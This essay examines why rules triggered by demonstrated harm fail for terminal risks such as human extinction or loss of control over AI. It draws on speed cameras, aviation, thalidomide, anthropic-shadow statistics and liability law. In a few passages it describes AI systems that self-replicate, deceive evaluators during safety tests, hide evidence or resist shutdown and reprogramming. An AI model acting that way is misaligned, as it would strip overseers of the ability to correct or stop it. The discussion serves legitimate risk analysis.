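# Governance that waits for harm, and risks that allow no second attempt

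## What it means to govern by demonstrated harm

Governing by demonstrated harm means waiting until someone has suffered an injury or a loss before a legal duty, power or penalty takes effect. Such a rule has a harm trigger. Courts apply one when they award damages after a crash, and councils apply one when they redesign a junction once enough people have died there. Other rules have a pre-harm trigger, meaning that the duty arises from a risk, a capability, an activity or a near miss before anyone is harmed. Most legal systems use both. The difference matters most for dangers that a society might not survive, because a harm trigger only works if somebody survives the first harm and can still act.

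British law has an example of each. In 2004, local partnerships of police and councils had to follow a guideline that a site should have had four accidents that killed or seriously injured someone in the previous three years before they put up a speed camera there. Lord Davies of Oldham gave the House of Lords that figure for the government in June 2004, according to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament.

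The Nuclear Installations Act 1965, by contrast, forbids installing or operating a nuclear reactor on a site without a licence, unless the reactor is part of a ship or vehicle. Breaking that rule in England and Wales can bring two years in prison, and the prosecution does not have to show that the reactor leaked, overheated or hurt anyone.

### The four pieces of a trigger

Both rules have the same four parts: the event that counts, the threshold it must reach, the person or body that must observe or prove it, and the duty or power that follows.

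The camera rule is triggered by fatal or serious collisions, while the licensing rule is triggered by an activity, whether or not there has been an accident. A single reactor of any size is enough to require a licence. The Department for Transport's *Use of Speed and Red-Light Cameras for Traffic Enforcement* (2007) records the camera criteria in their final national form. A fixed camera site needed at least three fatal or serious collisions per kilometre in the latest 36 months. It also needed a minimum score, with five points for each fatal or serious collision and one for each slight-injury collision. In a built-up area the minimum was 22 points per kilometre, so a site with exactly three fatal or serious collisions per kilometre, worth 15 points, also needed seven slight-injury collisions per kilometre. A survey also had to show that drivers were speeding.

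Authorities choose these numbers and revise them. In Leicestershire, the *Rules for proposed camera sites* (2015) kept the threshold of three per kilometre for fixed cameras long after the national programme had ended, but lowered the average required for long routes from the national figure of one to 0.75.

Someone must then show that the threshold has been reached. For cameras this means analysing collision records. A road can have three bad years by chance, so a rule that picks out roads at their worst will seem to cure some that would have improved anyway. The Department for Transport warned partnerships about this effect, known as regression to the mean. An independent evaluation of more than 4,100 camera sites found 42 per cent fewer deaths and serious injuries, and concluded that the benefit remained substantial after allowing for the effect. A licensing rule puts the burden on the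 company instead, so a reactor stays off if nobody produces evidence, whereas traffic would carry on as before. The company must apply for a licence, and the authority must attach whatever conditions it thinks necessary for safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which regulates British nuclear sites, says the resulting duties include staff training, emergency arrangements, control of modifications and the production of safety cases, which are documented arguments that a plant is safe.

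The last piece is the consequence. Four serious accidents made a site eligible for a scheme that let partnerships recover the cost of cameras from fines, but did not oblige anyone to install one. The speed limit already bound every driver on the road, whether or not anyone had been hurt there. The harm trigger therefore applied to one of the tools for enforcing a rule that did not itself depend on harm. From April 2007 the national criteria became optional, and the Department accepted that cameras could also help where residents were worried about speeding. The Queensland Government's *Crash history data selects camera locations* describes a system in which either crash history or assessed risk can lead to a site being chosen.

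American land managers have argued over all four pieces. Schultz and Nie (2012), in *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*, examined plans in which a public agency commits in advance to a particular action if monitoring shows a particular result. Some of these triggers work like a yellow light, calling for more protection when a species or habitat starts to suffer but before the agency reaches the legal limit. Schultz and Nie found that the hardest question was where to set the trigger, and that courts could often not enforce either the monitoring or the promised response. Even a precise threshold is of little use unless someone has the job and the money to measure it, and *Decision making triggers in adaptive management*, which covers salmon in the Columbia River, oil and gas development on federal land and a habitat conservation plan, describes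 disputes over who designed, carried out, interpreted and paid for the monitoring.

### Triggers from late to early

The event that triggers a rule largely determines how early the rule can operate. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguishes between law that steps in before an act, after the act, and after harm. For dangerous technologies, it helps to divide this range slightly differently, into four kinds of trigger.

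Proven harm is the latest of the possible triggers for intervention. Tort law, which compensates people for wrongs done to them, requires it, and so does contract law. A near miss, in which a dangerous act has taken place but caused no damage, is a somewhat earlier trigger. In Shavell's example, criminal law can punish a person who shoots at someone and misses. In AI policy, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, has proposed an international exchange for reports of near misses and safety failures as well as accidents, according to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026).

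Governance can also be triggered by a dangerous capability, when someone has found that a thing could do serious damage but it has not yet done any. In another of Shavell's cases, a court can order a person to stop keeping ferocious dogs before they bite anyone. The AI equivalent would be a test showing that a model can copy itself onto other computers without help. The earliest trigger is the activity itself. A restaurant may not open until it has passed an inspection, and a reactor may not start without a licence, because the legislature has already decided that the whole class of activity needs checking. Several AI laws set a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, which measures an activity and is a rough proxy for capability.

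Moving a trigger earlier has a price, since an early rule burdens many people who would never have hurt anyone. A late rule burdens fewer, and it rests on better evidence. Shavell explains the choice partly by asking who knows more about the danger. If the state has no idea how likely anyone is to step on an exposed live wire, it does better to penalise the injury than to guess at the right penalty for the wire, because the injury is itself evidence of danger. If the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and its users do not, the argument reverses, and an early ban may work better than a threat of punishment later. (The state could also simply tell people, as Shavell notes, where it can do so cheaply.)

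This is a serious argument for harm triggers, and it appears to extend to AI. Developers usually know more about their models than governments do, which by Shavell's reasoning favours later intervention. He lists other considerations that can outweigh this one, including that penalties are weak when the wrongdoer cannot pay them. The argument from information also assumes that people can still act on what they learn from the harm.

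### Terminal harm

Terminal harm is harm that leaves no survivors, or none who can correct the mistake. Whether harm is terminal depends on the condition of any survivors, not directly on the number of victims.

Harm can therefore be enormous, or even irreversible, without being terminal. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, and the governments that came out of it wrote new treaties and founded new institutions. The last known passenger pigeon died in 1914, but two years later the United States and Great Britain, acting for Canada, signed a treaty to protect other migratory birds. The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident permanently emptied the nearby Soviet city of Pripyat, but engineers and regulators elsewhere could still study the accident and change how they built and ran reactors.

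These cases also show that a harm can be terminal for one group but not for another. A disaster can destroy a city without destroying the state around it. For deciding whether a society can rely on harm triggers, the relevant group is everyone who might learn from the event and act on the lesson, including people in other countries. The line between terminal and survivable harm is not sharp. A catastrophe might leave scattered survivors with no working government or industry, and it is hard to say whether they could ever correct the mistake that caused it.

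Human extinction and a permanent loss of control over AI are the usual examples of outcomes that allow no second attempt. Extinction would leave nobody to try again, which is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom rules out trial and error as a way of managing such risks. Loss of control could qualify even if most people survived, provided that they could no longer switch off, retrain or overrule the AI systems concerned. Founding Fuel lists the abilities that worry the Strategic Foresight Group in this context: self-replication, acquiring resources without human help, deceiving evaluators during safety tests, and self-improvement without supervision. Such a loss might not be temporary, according to an argument published by Lawfare, because an AI system pursuing a goal that people do not share has a strong incentive to resist shutdown or reprogramming, either of which would prevent it from reaching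 the goal. Having that incentive does not mean the system would succeed. Some researchers think the probability of these two outcomes is high enough to justify halting development, while others think it is remote, and there is no series of past cases from which to calculate a rate.

A rule that waits for harm can act too late even when the harm is unlikely. Before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton had to consider whether the explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Scientists concluded that the chance was vanishingly small, according to Founding Fuel, and the test went ahead safely. If the explosion had ignited the atmosphere, a rule that waited for that harm would have protected nobody, so the physicists had to settle the question beforehand by argument and calculation.

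### Bans defined by their outcome

A rule that looks strict can have the same problem. On 20 September 2025, Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer by education who researches AI governance, made this point on the online forum LessWrong in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system able to match people across most intellectual work. Hernandez had repeatedly seen proposals to ban AGI that defined it as whatever AI companies might develop that could lead to human extinction. She argued that if extinction is the only thing that identifies what is banned, the rule cannot apply until extinction has happened, and then nobody is left to enforce it.

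Strictly, this holds for a ban that depends on the outcome itself. The proposals are slightly different because they use the word "could". A ban on anything that *could* cause extinction is formally a pre-harm rule, because it refers to a possibility. But it lacks the third piece of a trigger, which is who decides that a given system could have this effect, and on what evidence. A company can deny that any model it builds could cause extinction, and only the catastrophe would prove it wrong. In practice, the rule would take effect about as late as one that waits for the outcome.

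Hernandez proposes prohibiting precursors, the measurable things that come before the disaster. For AI she suggests, only as illustrations, autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception. Her model is nuclear arms control, which uses definite quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles able to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. This precedent is looser than she implies, because none of these figures is itself a treaty ban. International inspectors use the plutonium and uranium amounts to plan their checks, and the missile figures come from an export-control arrangement. The figures still show that governments can agree on numbers that apply long before a weapon goes off.

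Readers questioned whether anyone drafts bans the way Hernandez described. One replied that most proposals they had seen limit computing power or chips, such as a ban on owning more than eight top-end processors. Hernandez conceded that her claim "was probably too broad" and said she had mainly been thinking of advocacy campaigns. So the mistake seems more common in campaign slogans than in draft laws.

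People also disagree about how exact a definition has to be. An earlier LessWrong post, *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, questioned whether the difficulty of defining AGI was much of an obstacle, since the law uses fuzzy terms all the time. Hernandez answers that a society can recover from a court's error about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but not from the equivalent error about AGI. She also expects companies to work right up to any legal line, as multinationals do with tax. A reader who works in Tokyo offered Japan's tax authority as a counterexample. It deliberately keeps its lines vague and penalises companies that follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. That approach seems to depend on a confident regulator with wide discretion, which an international ban might not have.

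A precise definition can also target the wrong thing. Another reader pointed to the former American ban on assault weapons, which listed particular features of a gun. In this reader's view, many of those features made a gun look military more than they made it deadly, and powerful semi-automatic hunting rifles stayed legal. A ban on precursors to dangerous AI could similarly take effect in time but apply to systems that don't pose the danger.

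## How institutions learn from disasters, and why a terminal first harm stops them

Drafters of a ban on precursors have to guess in advance which features of a system make it dangerous. A harm trigger avoids this guess because the accident gives evidence of where the danger lies. After people are harmed, investigators examine the event and trace it to a cause. Politicians or officials then take up the problem and make a rule, and if the rule fits the cause, the same kind of harm happens less often.

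### Airliners, thalidomide and Chernobyl

Civil aviation has probably taken this process further than any other industry. On 10 January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first type of jet airliner to carry paying passengers, broke up in the air near Elba, Italy, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets while investigators looked for a cause, but the investigators had little wreckage to work from and suspected a fire. Engineers made dozens of modifications, and the Comets went back into service on 23 March. Sixteen days later another one broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

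Engineers at Farnborough in southern England put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin to imitate thousands of flights. The cabin eventually split because metal fatigue had started a crack at the corner of an opening in its wall. De Havilland redesigned the aircraft, and manufacturers in other countries could use the published findings in their own designs.

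Governments have since made this kind of inquiry routine. Under the international standards for accident investigation, which they first adopted in 1951, the sole purpose of an investigation is now to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not assign blame. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated that about one passenger boarding in 350,000 worldwide ended in death between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022 it was one in 13.7 million, a nearly 40-fold fall in risk. Better engines, navigation and pilot training account for some of this fall. Their effect is hard to separate from that of accident investigation, especially because investigations prompted some of these improvements.

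Drug regulation changed more abruptly. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. About 10,000 children were born with severe damage, most visibly shortened or missing limbs. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently linked the damage to the drug, and the manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany that November. The two doctors could make the link partly because such malformations were otherwise rare. If thalidomide had caused a modest increase in a common illness, it might have stayed on sale much longer.

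The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the company for more evidence. Congress nevertheless changed the law in October 1962. Before then, a company could start selling a new drug if the agency raised no objection within a fixed period. The new law required the agency to approve the drug first and the company to provide substantial evidence that it worked. Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963. In both countries, harm led to a pre-harm trigger for every later drug.

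The American rule only loosely matched the disaster that prompted it. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative, but it was unsafe. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and his bill was struggling in Congress until news of the deformed children revived it.

After the Chernobyl explosion on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, by which time workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it came into force a month later. It obliges a state to tell other countries when and where an accident happened if radioactive material could reach them. The negotiators could build on voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency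 had published the year before. The lesson was also a fairly easy one to act on, because it required states to report accidents but not to make their reactors safer. Governments did not adopt a broader treaty on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994.

### Which disasters change policy

These three cases are successes, but little changed after many other disasters. Thomas Birkland, an American political scientist, has spent much of his career studying the difference. His 1997 book *After Disaster* compared the political aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He treats them as potential "focusing events", a term John Kingdon coined in 1984 for crises that draw governments' attention to a neglected problem. In Kingdon's theory, this attention leads to change only if somebody has a solution ready and the political mood is favourable. Kefauver's bill and the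 nuclear guidelines were both ready solutions.

Birkland's definition is narrower than Kingdon's. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that the event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must cause harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, concentrated in a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can predict how much attention one will attract.

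Many disasters attract some attention and then change nothing. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States also get enormous attention but seldom lead to new laws, because rival campaigners fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem. DeLeo, Birkland and their co-authors add that a single event usually isn't enough. Governments tend to act after repeated experience of the same problem, sometimes including that of neighbouring places, and they have only a short time to act before the public loses interest.

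Passing a law doesn't prove that anyone has learned anything either. Many laws passed after disasters give existing programmes more money without any review of whether they work. Governments can also learn one lesson at the expense of another. According to Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, a summary of his publications, he and a co-author found that the American government's focus on homeland security after the September 2001 attacks had weakened its ability to manage natural disasters, as Hurricane Katrina revealed in 2005.

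The COVID-19 pandemic did not fit Birkland's definition, because experts had expected a pandemic, it spread over months, and it affected the whole world. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of several infectious diseases in the *New York Times* and in the record of congressional debates from 1995 to 2020. The pandemic had a profound effect on what journalists and legislators talked about, but the study, published in March 2021 after more than two million people had died, found that it had not yet produced robust lessons for similar hazards. That was early to judge, but it suggests that people may learn less from a slow disaster than from a sudden one of the same size. This would matter for AI if people lost control gradually, with no single day on which everyone noticed.

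### Wildavsky's case for waiting

Learning from disasters is therefore slow and unreliable, but the alternative is to rely on prediction, which the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought was usually worse. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the classic defence of learning by experience, he argued that taking risks is one of the ways societies become safer. He contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", in which nobody may try anything until they can show that it will do no harm. Trial without error depends on anticipation, which he described as "a mode of control by a central mind" (quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, Hidden Cove's essay on the book). He generally preferred resilience, the ability to recover from errors and come out of them better prepared.

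His case starts from the observation that the same activity often brings both safety and danger. He opened the book with joggers, who have a higher risk of a heart attack while exercising but a lower one overall. A regulator who looked only at the hour of exercise would ban jogging. Many technologies also bring both, and their benefits are often harder to foresee than their dangers, so a rule that demands proof of safety at the start tends to eliminate benefits that nobody has yet thought of. Trying technologies out reveals both their benefits and their dangers.

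Wildavsky also thought that freezing today's safest practice makes it harder to find a safer one. According to Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political thought, he observed that most improvements in medicine, public health and manufactured products had come from trial and error. Banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use could make matters worse if manufacturers replaced it with one they knew much less about. The Comet's history partly supports him. The engineers of 1954 were competent and had tested the cabin before it went into service, but they didn't properly understand how it would fatigue until aircraft had failed.

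Wildavsky applied the argument to nuclear power. The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down on 28 March 1979. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated four days later, he denied that the accident had refuted his view that refusing all risk is the greatest risk of all. He wrote that accidents show that risk is part of life. Three Mile Island was a good example of a survivable error, since the containment building held in most of the radioactive material and the industry overhauled operator training.

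According to Routledge's description of his book, Wildavsky thought society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm instead of waiting for it. His case for waiting seems strong where errors are small and many people are trying different things, because everyone else can then learn from one person's failure. The difficulty is recognising the exceptions before the trial takes place.

### What learning from harm requires

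The engineers at Farnborough relied on conditions that do not hold after every disaster. They were still alive, the airline and the government still existed, and there were still passengers who would benefit from a stronger fuselage. One Comet was also much like another, so a crack in one revealed a weakness in all of them. A war or a political collapse is harder to learn from, because the next one may start quite differently.

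Investigators must also be able to identify the cause. The crash investigators could test a fuselage in a tank, and Lenz could ask mothers which drugs they had taken. An AI system might be harder to examine if nobody understood its internal workings, or if it had hidden the evidence of what it did. Finally, investigators need enough time to act before the next event. The 21 people near Naples died because the airline stopped waiting before the investigators had found the cause.

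Suppose a share *q* of first accidents are terminal. A government that acts only after an accident then has a probability of 1 − *q* of being able to respond. If one first accident in ten is terminal, that probability is 90 per cent, and a better response would not reduce the 10 per cent chance that the government never gets to respond.

Now suppose that people survive the first accident and that the government needs *T* years to write a rule. If accidents arrive at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of having none during those *T* years is exp(−*rT*). The chance that another accident comes before the rule does is therefore

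1 − exp(−*rT*).

If an accident happens every five years on average, *r* is 0.2. If the rule also takes five years to write, there is a 63 per cent chance that another accident will happen first. If the government could write it in five months, as negotiators did with the notification convention, the chance would drop to 8 per cent.

To combine the two calculations, suppose that a share *q* of later accidents are also terminal. Terminal accidents then occur at a rate of *qr* a year, and the chance of reaching the rule without one is (1 − *q*) × exp(−*qrT*). With *q* at one in ten and a five-year wait, that chance is about 81 per cent, so the delay nearly doubles the chance of a terminal accident, from 10 to 19 per cent. The risk is higher still if legislators need several accidents before they act, as research on focusing events suggests they often do. If they need three, the chance of getting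 through them all is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent, even if they then write the rule immediately.

This is only a sketch. It assumes that accidents arrive at a constant rate, that each is equally likely to be terminal, and that the rule works perfectly once it exists. In practice people might become more careful after the first accident without any new rule, which would lower *r*. On the other hand, a technology that was becoming more powerful might have increasingly dangerous accidents, which would raise *q*. (Near misses can also provide some of the same lessons without the harm, if anyone reports them.)

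The more serious limitation is that nobody can measure *q* by counting past accidents, because every accident that people could study left survivors to study it.

### What a clean record shows

The absence of a disaster is evidence that it is unlikely, but the strength of that evidence depends on the length of the record. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, roughly 80 years ago. Suppose for simplicity that the chance of nuclear war has been the same in every year, and call it *p*. The probability of getting through 80 years without one is then (1 − *p*)⁸⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3.7 per cent.

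Eighty years without nuclear war put an upper bound of about 3.7 per cent on the yearly risk, with 95 per cent confidence. If the risk were any higher, the chance of going 80 years without a nuclear war would be less than one in twenty. But a yearly risk of 3.7 per cent is still very high. If it continued, the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 80 years would be 95 per cent.

The bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. A risk of one in a million would fit the record even better, and the record is too short to rule out either figure. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. The bound is much looser for a new technology: five years without a catastrophe, which is longer than ChatGPT has been public, would put the upper bound on the yearly risk at about 45 per cent.

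A calculation like this leaves out everything else people know. Engineers can study how a system might fail, and they can sometimes show that a particular failure is impossible. They should do this where the record is short, because waiting for a longer record means running the risk in the meantime.

### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers think that a clean record is even weaker evidence of safety when the disaster would have killed everyone. Nobody can find such a disaster in their own past, because nobody would have survived it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this leads people to systematically underestimate such risks. They used "anthropic shadow" to mean the part of history that observers cannot see because it is incompatible with their existence.

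Their simplest model has a single event, such as a supervolcanic eruption, that happens with probability *P* and that humanity survives with probability *Q*. In their example, *P* is one half and *Q* is one tenth. Suppose there are 1,000 planets like Earth. An eruption happens on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. With the 500 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was one in two, which is 5.5 times the rate survivors would estimate from the histories of the inhabited planets.

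In general the true probability exceeds the one that survivors observe by a factor of

(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*,

which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that for events certain to extinguish humanity, estimates based on history deserve no confidence at all. They applied the argument mainly to natural hazards, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars, where scientists rely largely on traces left on Earth. The problem is smaller where there is independent evidence. Astronomers can look for asteroids directly, for example, and don't have to depend on counting craters.

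The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks the anthropic shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he accepts the calculation of how many past eruptions survivors should expect if they already know the true rate. But he argues that this is the wrong question, because real survivors know how many eruptions there were and want to work out the rate.

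Thomas argues that, for them, two effects cancel out. Surviving for a long time is evidence that eruptions are rare, but people who have survived are likely to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. He thinks Ćirković and colleagues concentrate on the second effect and neglect the first.

Suppose that people have lived through eleven periods with one eruption, that they had a one-in-ten chance of surviving each eruption, and that they are deciding whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one half or one eleventh. Surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times more likely at the lower rate. Given survival, exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times more likely at the higher rate, which is the effect behind the anthropic shadow. Combined, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to one. Getting one head in eleven coin tosses would favour a one-in-eleven chance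 of heads over one half by the same ratio. The deadliness of the eruptions doesn't affect the comparison because the chance of surviving a given number of eruptions is the same at either rate.

Thomas suggests that the anthropic shadow is tempting because of a misleading analogy with fishing. A net with six-inch holes catches only large fish, so the catch doesn't show how many small ones there are. The analogy fails because how long people have survived is closely related to how often eruptions happen, while the size of a net's holes normally has nothing to do with what lives in the pond. He also imagines a Martian watching Earth from safety, and argues that the Martian and an Earthling who know the same history should estimate the same risk, even though only the Martian could have seen humanity die out.

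Thomas acknowledges that this part of his argument is controversial. Fatal eruptions change how many people ever exist, and philosophers disagree about what someone should infer from being one of those people. He replies that ordinary reasoning about chance shouldn't depend on how people would think if they had no idea who they were. His position seems stronger, at least in the simple model.

If Thomas is right, the 3.7 per cent bound applies to terminal events as well as survivable ones, but if Ćirković and colleagues are right, even that bound is too reassuring. The disagreement matters most for natural hazards, for which humanity has a long record. Thomas discusses a 2019 calculation by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall based on the roughly 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*' existence. That record supports a natural extinction risk of one in 100 million a year a million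 times more strongly than a risk of seven in 100,000, and in Thomas's view it needs no correction for the anthropic shadow. But humanity has had nuclear weapons for only a few decades and genetic engineering for even less time, so the record for technologies like these is too short to give much reassurance on either view.

### Why unprecedented risks get neglected

Institutions could in principle make up for the missing experience by thinking ahead. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom explained why they might not be good at it. He defined an existential risk as a threat that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

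Bostrom ruled out trial and error for existential risks, but people developed their attitudes and institutions through trial and error with repeated disasters that left survivors. His examples include car accidents, earthquakes, both world wars, smallpox, AIDS and Chernobyl. He concluded that these institutions, and the fears that go with them, may be badly matched to a danger that has never occurred. He added that markets are likely to do too little to reduce existential risks, because the reduction benefits everyone in the world whether or not they pay for it.

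Bostrom's remedy is foresight, along with a willingness to take decisive preventive action and accept its economic costs and moral burdens. His own paper shows how difficult foresight is. It ranks the ways humanity might come to a sudden end, in rough order of probability. The deliberate misuse of self-replicating nanotechnology comes first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we may be living, and badly programmed superintelligence. Bostrom offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion, but a government that followed it would have started with nanotechnology, and more than twenty years later nobody has built the tiny replicating robots he had in mind. This fits Wildavsky's doubts about predicting which dangers will matter.

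In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, tries to explain the neglect in more detail. He starts from the tragedy of the commons, in which each person has a reason to overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery, until it is ruined. Societies can overcome that problem by learning from experience to act together. Rare catastrophes give them no such experience, and Wiener calls the resulting mismanagement a tragedy of the uncommons.

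He identifies three causes. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, and an unprecedented catastrophe has none. They also become numb to very large numbers of deaths, so their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the harm. Finally, deterrence is weak because those responsible for a catastrophe may not expect any court to be left to punish them.

One consequence is that the usual disagreement between experts and the public reverses. After an air crash, passengers tend to be more frightened than statisticians think they should be. Wiener suggests that with rare catastrophic risks, experts worry more than the public does. Elected governments may then have little reason to listen to the experts, because no focusing event has made voters care.

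Wiener also argues that the best reason to act early against rare catastrophic risks is that people cannot learn about them from experience. This reason is more precise than scientific uncertainty, which advocates of the precautionary principle generally cite, because uncertainty is everywhere. A new medicine has uncertain side effects, but doctors can give it to a few volunteers, watch what happens and stop. Wildavsky's method works there, and on Wiener's reasoning it should give way only where the first serious error might rule out another attempt.

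Even in those cases, Wiener warns, a precaution can create dangers of its own. Wildavsky worried that banning a familiar chemical would lead manufacturers to use a less familiar one. Such a substitution is far more dangerous when the risks are catastrophic, because a measure meant to prevent one catastrophe could make another more likely, and people would have no chance to learn from that mistake either.

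## Liability and penalties when no one is left to sue

Wiener observes that people responsible for a catastrophe may not expect a court to punish them. This is a weakness in liability, one of the law's main ways of preventing accidents. Liability has a harm trigger, but a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid it, so liability can change the company's behavior years before anyone is hurt. This effect, known as deterrence, is probably the best answer to the complaint that harm triggers always come too late.

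### How the prospect of paying prevents harm

Suppose a factory has a 1 per cent chance of a fire that would do $10 million of damage to its neighbours. If the owner must pay for all of it, the risk costs the owner $100,000 on average. A sprinkler system that halves the risk is worth $50,000 to the owner, who will buy it for $30,000 even if no inspector requires it.

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the general version. A company spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident *p*(*x*) falls as it spends more, and an accident does damage *h*. The best outcome for society is the lowest possible total of

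*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*,

which is the cost of care plus the expected damage. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Its own expected costs are then also *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, so it chooses the level of care that is best for everyone. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. This can produce the same level of care, but the courts have to work out what the right level is. With strict liability they need to observe only the damage, and nobody in government has to estimate *p*(*x*) at all.

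In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell identified four considerations that decide whether liability is better than regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it in full, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits the typical private accident, while serious hazards to health or the environment usually call for direct regulation. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he found that using both is generally better than relying on either alone, since regulators know too little about risks and companies sometimes escape paying.

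Developers know their own models better than others do, which favours liability for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Liability also requires that developers can pay for the harm they cause and would be sued for it. These conditions are much harder to meet, and both fail after a terminal harm.

### A developer with $500 billion

A person or company that cannot pay for the harm it causes is "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they lose everything in both cases. An electricity company with $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on its safety.

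The gap is far larger for human extinction. Suppose an AI developer has $500 billion in assets and its next model has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people. At $10 million per life, the damage would be $80 quadrillion and the expected loss $800 trillion, about seven times the world's annual economic output. The developer could pay at most $500 billion, so its expected liability is at most $5 billion. That is 160,000 times smaller than the expected loss, and it falls to zero if no court survives to collect the money.

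Suppose the developer could reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent by spending $1 billion on safety. The reduction would be worth $80 trillion to the world but at most $500 million to the developer, so the developer would lose money by making it.

American agencies value a life at close to $10 million when they assess small risks to many people. It is doubtful whether that figure means much when everyone would die, but even at $10,000 a life, the expected loss would be 160 times the maximum expected liability.

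Damages would use up the developer's money well before a disaster killed everyone. At $10 million a life, 50,000 deaths would take all its assets, and every further death would cost it nothing. In Noema, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes this point using the example of an AI system that kills a million people and bankrupts its developer, which then has no financial reason to care whether the harm is even greater.

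The developer's staff presumably don't want to die either. But if there are 5,000 of them and they value their lives at the same rate, a 1 per cent risk costs them $500 million in total, which is still tiny compared with the cost to everyone else. They may also think the model is safer than it is, or that a rival will build it anyway.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

One possible remedy is stricter liability. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would make frontier developers strictly liable if an AI model killed 100 people, seriously injured 500, did more than $1 billion of property damage in a year or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted autonomously,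 or use contracts to pass the cost to their customers. All the developers who had contributed to a model would be jointly liable, so victims could recover the full amount from any of them.

This would help survivors, who might otherwise struggle to prove what a developer had done wrong inside a system that few people understand. It would also let them seek damages from more companies, although the bill exempts passive investors and lenders. But the bill doesn't require developers to hold any minimum assets or insurance. If ten developers with $500 billion each were jointly liable for killing everyone, their combined $5 trillion would cover one 16,000th of the damage.

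Strict liability can even give a judgment-proof company less reason to be careful than negligence does. Suppose the developer in the example could halve its 1 per cent risk with a $3 billion safety programme. Under strict liability, the programme would cut its expected payment from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, saving less than it cost. Under negligence, if the courts regarded the programme as reasonable care, the developer would escape liability and save the whole $5 billion, so it would buy the programme. Shavell proved a general version of this result in 1986, but it too depends on the developer expecting a court to exist after the accident.

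Compulsory insurance addresses the shortage of money more directly. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, describes a person with $100,000 in assets who has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person's expected liability is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000. Someone who gets little benefit from the activity may give it up. An insurer that can see how careful each customer is can also charge careful customers less.

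If an insurer can't observe how careful a firm is, compulsory cover can make the firm less careful. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $200 million of its own must carry a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. The company might skip safety inspections that don't affect its premium, whereas without insurance it would risk losing its own $200 million. AI insurers could have the same difficulty, since they would need to judge the safety of systems that even the developers don't fully understand.

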